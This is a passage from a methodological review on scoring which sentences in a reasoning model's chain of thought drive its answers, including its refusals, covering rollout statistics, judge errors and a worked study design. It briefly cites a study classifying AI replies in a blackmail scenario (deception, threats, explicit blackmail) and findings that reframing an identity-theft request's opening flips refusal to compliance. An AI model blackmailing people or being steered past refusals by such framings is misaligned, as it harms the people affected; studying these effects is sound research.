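Much of the critics' success on wrong responses may come from recognizing steps that state a final answer, which are easy to spot and often consequential in those responses. Du and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Recomputing the scores without those steps would show how much else the critics learned.

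Du and colleagues conclude that the text of right responses contains little usable information about which steps matter. They note that larger critics did hardly better than small ones. This is good evidence that the critics didn't simply lack reading ability, but training on more traces might still help. The weakness on right responses also depends on which outcome is measured. When critics had to find steps that changed the chance of a *correct* answer, they did worse overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on right responses as on wrong ones.

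A critic trained on thousands of scored steps missed most of the pivotal sentences in successful reasoning, so a person who has seen a few in other traces has little reason to expect to do better by eye. The scores can still be reliable, because a sentence can have a large, repeatable effect that depends on details a reader wouldn't notice.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports more encouraging results. The researchers ran one model's traces through a second model, then trained a small classifier on the second model's activations to predict which steps were important for the first. This classifier did as well as one trained on the first model's own activations. The researchers suggest that importance is "a more universal concept" rather than specific to a model.

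That conclusion goes too far, because the classifier learned from the first model's labels. The experiment shows that the second model's activations contain information about which steps affect the first model's answer. Testing whether the same steps affect the second model's own answer requires rollouts from the second model.

### Scoring one model's steps with another model's rollouts

Some training methods assume that one model's rollouts can be used to score another model's steps. Du and colleagues criticize one of these, Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Peiyi Wang and colleagues for training reward models. Math-Shepherd scores each step with 8 rollouts from a second model, the completer, instead of from the model that wrote the step.

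The small number of rollouts matters less for training than for interpretation. With 8 rollouts from each of two prefixes and rates near 50%, the difference between the rates has a standard error of 25 percentage points, too large for the difference to be useful for a single step. But a reward model learns from many steps, so much of this noise averages out.

Resampling a chain of thought with a different model from the one that wrote it introduces errors that more rollouts don't remove, because they only make the estimate of a step's effect on the new model more precise. Suppose a step raises the original model's chance of success from 40% to 80%. A stronger model might succeed 96% of the time before the step and 98% after it, while a much weaker one might go from 2% to 4%. With either model, the step's measured advantage would be 2 percentage points instead of 40.

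The assumption is more reasonable for finding mistakes than for finding pivotal steps. A wrong calculation can mislead any model that continues from it, but a useful idea raises a model's chance of success only if that model might otherwise have missed it.

Experiments with shared traces suggest that the choice of completer matters. *CoT-X* (2025) tested eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 groups and found that traces helped more within a group than across groups. DeepSeek-R1 traces also helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3 traces helped DeepSeek-R1 models. These results are for whole traces, but they make it unlikely that a prefix is equally useful to every model. *Reasoning that Travels* raises the possibility that a completer copies its answer from the trace. With such a completer, the first sentence that states the answer could get a high score even if the author model had settled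 on that answer much earlier.

No published study appears to have scored the same trace with rollouts from several model families and compared which sentences were pivotal. The evidence across families therefore covers only which kinds of sentence are pivotal. Comparing individual sentences in an average trace from *Thought Anchors* would take about 43,000 rollouts, with two sets of 100 per sentence boundary from the model that wrote the trace, to measure the noise, and one set of 100 from a model in another family.

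### Stronger models and early answers

When a model is likely to answer correctly before it writes anything, a sentence can raise its chance of success by less. Du and colleagues sorted responses by how the chance of a correct answer changed over the trace. In 24% of responses by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, rollouts were more likely than not to succeed from every prefix, including the first. That share was 61% with thinking mode on. The share with thinking mode off also rose with model size, from 25% at 1.7 billion parameters to 39% at 8 billion.

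Most of this growth came from problems on which the chance of success had never been high. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode and larger models improve results mainly by making success likely from the start, and much less by producing more recoveries. They left out thinking-mode responses of more than 600 steps, which made up 19% of the total and probably came from harder problems. Even if none of those was likely to succeed throughout, the overall share would be about 49%, twice the share with thinking mode off.

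Traces in which success is likely throughout can still contain pivotal sentences, since a single sentence could raise the success rate from 65% to 95%. Large increases are impossible only when the starting rate is already close to 100%. This fits the differences between datasets, as responses to AIME problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while fewer responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH500 problems did.

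Wrong answers follow a different pattern. In the models without thinking mode, only 1–3% of wrong responses were committed to the wrong answer from the start, and in about half of cases one step accounted for at least half of the rise in that answer's probability. In thinking mode, 12% of wrong responses were committed from the start, and only 24% had such a step. Searching for one decisive mistake is therefore more likely to succeed in the shorter traces of models without thinking mode.

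Differences in starting rates also complicate comparisons between weak and strong models. If a sentence is pivotal for the weak model but has no effect on the strong one, the strong model may reason differently, or it may already have been likely to answer correctly before that sentence. Comparing the models on problems that both sometimes get wrong is fairer, but if those problems are chosen separately for each pair of models, results for different pairs may come from different problems.

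## Measuring pivotal sentences for refusals

Sentence scores are harder to measure when the outcome is a refusal. The judge, the language model that labels the replies, makes mistakes. The model under study also does nearly the same thing every time on most prompts, which leaves little for a sentence to change.

### Refusal rates and borderline prompts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured refusals by four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 benign prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 13% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the benign ones, while GPT-OSS-20B refused 74% and 45%.

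These averages don't show whether a model's replies to the same prompt vary. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored up to 25 replies per prompt from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.23. If every prompt had the same chance of a compliant reply, the scores for a single prompt would have a standard deviation of about 0.42. The actual standard deviation averaged 0.045, as it would if replies were evenly split between refusal and full compliance on 9% of prompts and never varied on the rest. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's replies varied much more, with an average standard deviation of 0.21.

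Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore resampled only borderline prompts. They required a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across all replies to a prompt, but at most 0.03 on average among replies that shared a chain of thought. Each prompt had five traces, so in practice two had to end one way and three the other.

Five traces are too few to show that a prompt is balanced. A prompt whose traces end in refusal 10% of the time still has an 8% chance of producing a two-to-three split, compared with 62.5% for an evenly balanced prompt. If such lopsided prompts outnumbered balanced ones eight to one, they would make up about half of the selected prompts. New runs of the selected prompts would show how many are lopsided.

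The second threshold also keeps only prompts where the trace determines the outcome, so the selected prompts aren't evidence of how often traces matter in general. The selected prompts also differ between models. The published examples include a request for help with identity theft for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and a request for a post against surrogacy for GPT-OSS-20B. If refusals form differently in the two models, the difference in prompts may be part of the reason.

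### Studies that resample or truncate refusal traces

Two studies come closest to scoring sentences by their effect on refusals.

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Ri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B |
| Prompts | 32 borderline prompts per model | 250 harmful and 250 benign, chosen at random |
| Where they cut the trace | At every sentence | Before and after each change of stance |
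| Samples per cut | 10 | 100 |
| Judge | GPT-OSS-20B with the StrongREJECT scoring rubric | Four safety classifiers |
| Uncertainty | Spread across prompts | Significance test for each change |

The outcome often settled after the first sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. With 10 rollouts, a refusal rate has a standard error of up to 0.16, so these results describe the overall trend within traces better than the effect of any one sentence.

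Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested opening sentences separately, with 15 rollouts each. For the identity theft request, an opening that presented the question as someone else's led to refusal every time. A similar opening that presented it as the model's own question had an average compliance score of 0.98, a difference too large for rollout noise to explain.

They also gave the same openings to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Of the 28 openings published for six prompts, 23 had average scores on the same side of 0.5 in both models. For the other five, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B complied more. This is direct evidence that a sentence's effect can carry over to another model, but both models learned from the same larger model, and the examples illustrate a pattern the researchers had already noticed.

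An embedding-based semantic filter would probably treat many of these openings as restatements of one another, although their effects on refusal are nearly opposite.

Ri and colleagues looked for visible switches between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning one way, the other or neither. Only 15–34% of traces contained a switch. About three quarters of switches came when the refusal rate was already at most 5% or at least 95%, and 71–92% of all switches had no statistically significant effect. The significant effects went in the expected direction 87–98% of the time.

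These figures imply that 100 traces from randomly chosen prompts contain only about 9 to 19 switches with a detectable effect. Smaller effects may be more common, since 100 samples per cut often miss changes of less than 20 points when the outcome is uncertain. The procedure may also have made the model answer immediately after each cut. If so, it would miss sentences that affect the answer by changing later reasoning, as the forced-answer tests in mathematics did.

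The two studies sampled different prompts, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether the chain of thought matters for refusals. Ri and colleagues predicted the outcome from the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%. That is unsurprising if most prompts have a clear outcome, and the chain of thought could still decide the outcome for the few that don't.

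### How judge errors change a score

A judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as something else. If the true refusal rate is $\theta$, the rate that the judge reports is on average

$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) uses this formula to correct accuracy scores, and it applies equally to refusal rates. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the factor in front of $\theta$ (Youden's $J$) is 0.85. In the phone example, true refusal rates of 40% and 60% appear as 39% and 56%, so a change of 20 percentage points appears as 17.

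Dividing 0.17 by 0.85 recovers the true change, but it enlarges the standard error by the same factor. Detecting the change therefore takes about $1/0.85^2 \approx 1.4$ times as many rollouts. The KL score falls by a larger proportion, from 0.081 to 0.058, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the change.

This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates before and after the sentence. Suppose the doubt about ownership doesn't change the true refusal rate, which is 40% both before and after it. But helpful replies after the doubt more often open with a warning that only the lawful owner should proceed. The judge misclassifies some of these as refusals, so its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.70, and the reported refusal rate rises from 39% to 54%.

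The result is a false pivot of 15 points. More rollouts would make it look more certain, and it would pass split-half replication. If the analyst measured the judge's errors only on replies from before the sentence, correcting for them would increase the false effect to 18 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in comparisons between models. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using the same correction for both models could reverse the sign of a real difference between them. Nobody seems to have measured how much $J$ varies across a single sentence, but sentences that express doubt are likely to change the wording of replies.

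The judge should also not see the chain of thought. Otherwise the sentence under test could influence the label without changing the response. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed their judge only the prompt and the final response.

### Agreement between judges and people

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its two judges agreed with a human reader on 91% of 89 replies, most of them chosen to be difficult. The 89 exclude 11 replies on which the judges disagreed with each other. In seven of the eight disagreements with the human reader, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the reader labelled it compliance, which is the kind of error in the false pivot above.

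The classifier in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) matched two annotators about 92% of the time, but 86% of the replies were refusals, so labelling every reply a refusal would have done nearly as well. An analyst needs to measure a classifier's sensitivity and specificity separately, on replies to the prompt under study.

Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the usual StrongREJECT judge with GPT-OSS-20B, which was also one of the models they studied. They checked that the two judges gave similar distributions of scores on 200 replies, but judges with similar distributions can still disagree about individual replies.

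### Partial compliance

People also find partial compliance hard to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals and 79% of compliant replies, but only 49% of partial refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators were divided on about 11% of replies, which the automatic classifier labelled as refusals.

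Forcing such replies into two classes can create or hide an effect. Suppose 40% of replies in the phone example are refusals and 60% give full instructions. After a sentence is added, 40% are refusals, 20% give full instructions, and 40% give vague advice. The sentence's measured effect on the refusal rate is zero if vague advice counts as compliance, but 40 percentage points if it counts as refusal.

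An average compliance score would reflect the change, but it can be ambiguous. The StrongREJECT rubric scores refusals 0 and other replies by how specific and convincing they are. An average of 0.5 could mean that every reply is hedged or that half comply fully and half refuse, and the distribution of scores distinguishes the two cases.

Sorting replies into three classes seems to be a workable compromise. *FalseReject* (2025) reports 92.5% agreement between a judge and the majority of nine annotators on refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge and two reviewers sorted replies into helping, deflecting and refusing. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. It was lower, between 0.51 and 0.59, on whether the model had engaged with the user's reason for wanting to break a rule.

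Sorting replies into more categories requires clearer rules. For the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini classify replies as acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats or explicit blackmail. They instructed it to identify the dominant strategy, but also allowed several categories to be true and requested a separate verdict on each. If one reply counts in two categories, the shares add up to more than 100% and no longer form the single distribution that the KL formula requires. An analyst could count only the most severe or the dominant category for each reply, and the scores may depend on that choice.

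The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. The blackmail prompt instructs the judge to look for subtle manipulation or resistance, which probably catches more threats but also produces more false alarms. The StrongREJECT prompt instructs the judge to give higher specificity scores when in doubt, which makes borderline replies more likely to count as compliance.

### What carries over from mathematics

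No published study appears to report how well sentence scores for refusals agree between repeated measurements, but some results from mathematics should still apply. Rollouts from a fixed prefix are independent draws whatever the outcome, so the formulas for standard errors and minimum detectable effects still hold for rates based on the judge's labels. Refusal scores also share the problems of false alarms from testing many sentences, correlated errors in neighbouring scores and an exaggerated score for the top sentence.

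The 97–99% replication rate of changepoint labels may not hold for refusals. Du and colleagues set their penalty using the lengths of mathematics traces, and refusal traces may be much shorter, with fewer batches to pool. Their procedure also requires at least two prefixes in every segment. If the first sentence decides the outcome, only the bare prompt comes before the jump, so the procedure can't place the changepoint correctly. Yamaguchi and colleagues often saw outcomes settle at the first sentence, so that sentence needs its own test.

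Estimates of how many steps are pivotal, and of which types matter most, don't carry over to refusals. The estimates depend on the task even within mathematics, and a refusal trace contains no calculations that could be wrong.

### A design for the phone example

Suppose an analyst wants to know which sentences in a model's chain of thought make it refuse a request to unlock a dead relative's phone. The following design uses invented results.

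1. **Define the outcome.** Before running anything, the analyst decides that a refusal is any reply without usable instructions for unlocking the phone. A reply that only suggests contacting the manufacturer therefore counts as a refusal, but the judge records it under a separate label so that the analyst can check the alternative definition.
2. **Run a pilot.** The analyst generates 100 complete runs from the bare prompt, and 40 end in refusal. The 95% interval is about 30–50%, so the prompt is borderline. The analyst picks one trace at random, which has 40 sentences, and generates 50 rollouts at each of its 41 boundaries. Two sentences stand out, including the doubt about ownership. The analyst adds the first sentence regardless of its score.
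3. **Choose an effect size.** The analyst decides that a change of less than 0.20 would not matter for the purpose at hand. With a perfect judge, detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 94 rollouts at each boundary. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 raises this to about 132, and a Bonferroni correction for three sentences raises it to about 176. The analyst rounds up to 200.
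4. **Generate a second set.** The analyst sets the pilot rollouts aside and generates 200 new ones on each side of the three sentences, or 1,200 in total. For the doubt about ownership, the judge reports 78 refusals before the sentence and 112 after it. The difference is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.049, which passes the corrected test.
5. **Check the judge.** People label 100 randomly chosen replies from each side of each sentence. They don't know which side a reply came from or how the judge labelled it.

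For the doubt about ownership, the human labels show that the judge missed 4 refusals before the sentence and wrongly reported 3. After the sentence, it missed 6 and wrongly reported 2. The analyst adds the net error on each side to the judge's rate:

$$0.39 + \frac{4-3}{100} = 0.40, \qquad 0.56 + \frac{6-2}{100} = 0.60$$

The corrected effect is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.06 including uncertainty from the human labels. This correction is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. A refined version performed well in Fiedler's simulations because it uses separate human labels for each group. In the false-pivot example, the judge would miss about 4 refusals after the sentence and wrongly count 18 other responses as refusals, so the same correction would reduce the judge's refusal rate from 54% to 40% and the effect to zero.

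The whole design takes about 3,350 rollouts and 600 human labels. Annotators for *FalseReject* took an average of 73 seconds per reply, so one person would need about 12 hours. A second person should label at least some of the same replies, because disagreement about partial compliance would make the human labels unreliable as well.

To learn whether doubts about ownership also matter in other traces, the analyst would draw perhaps 20 more traces at random and repeat steps 4 and 5 for every such doubt in them. Choosing only traces that end in refusal would bias the average, because doubts that pushed the model towards refusing would be overrepresented.
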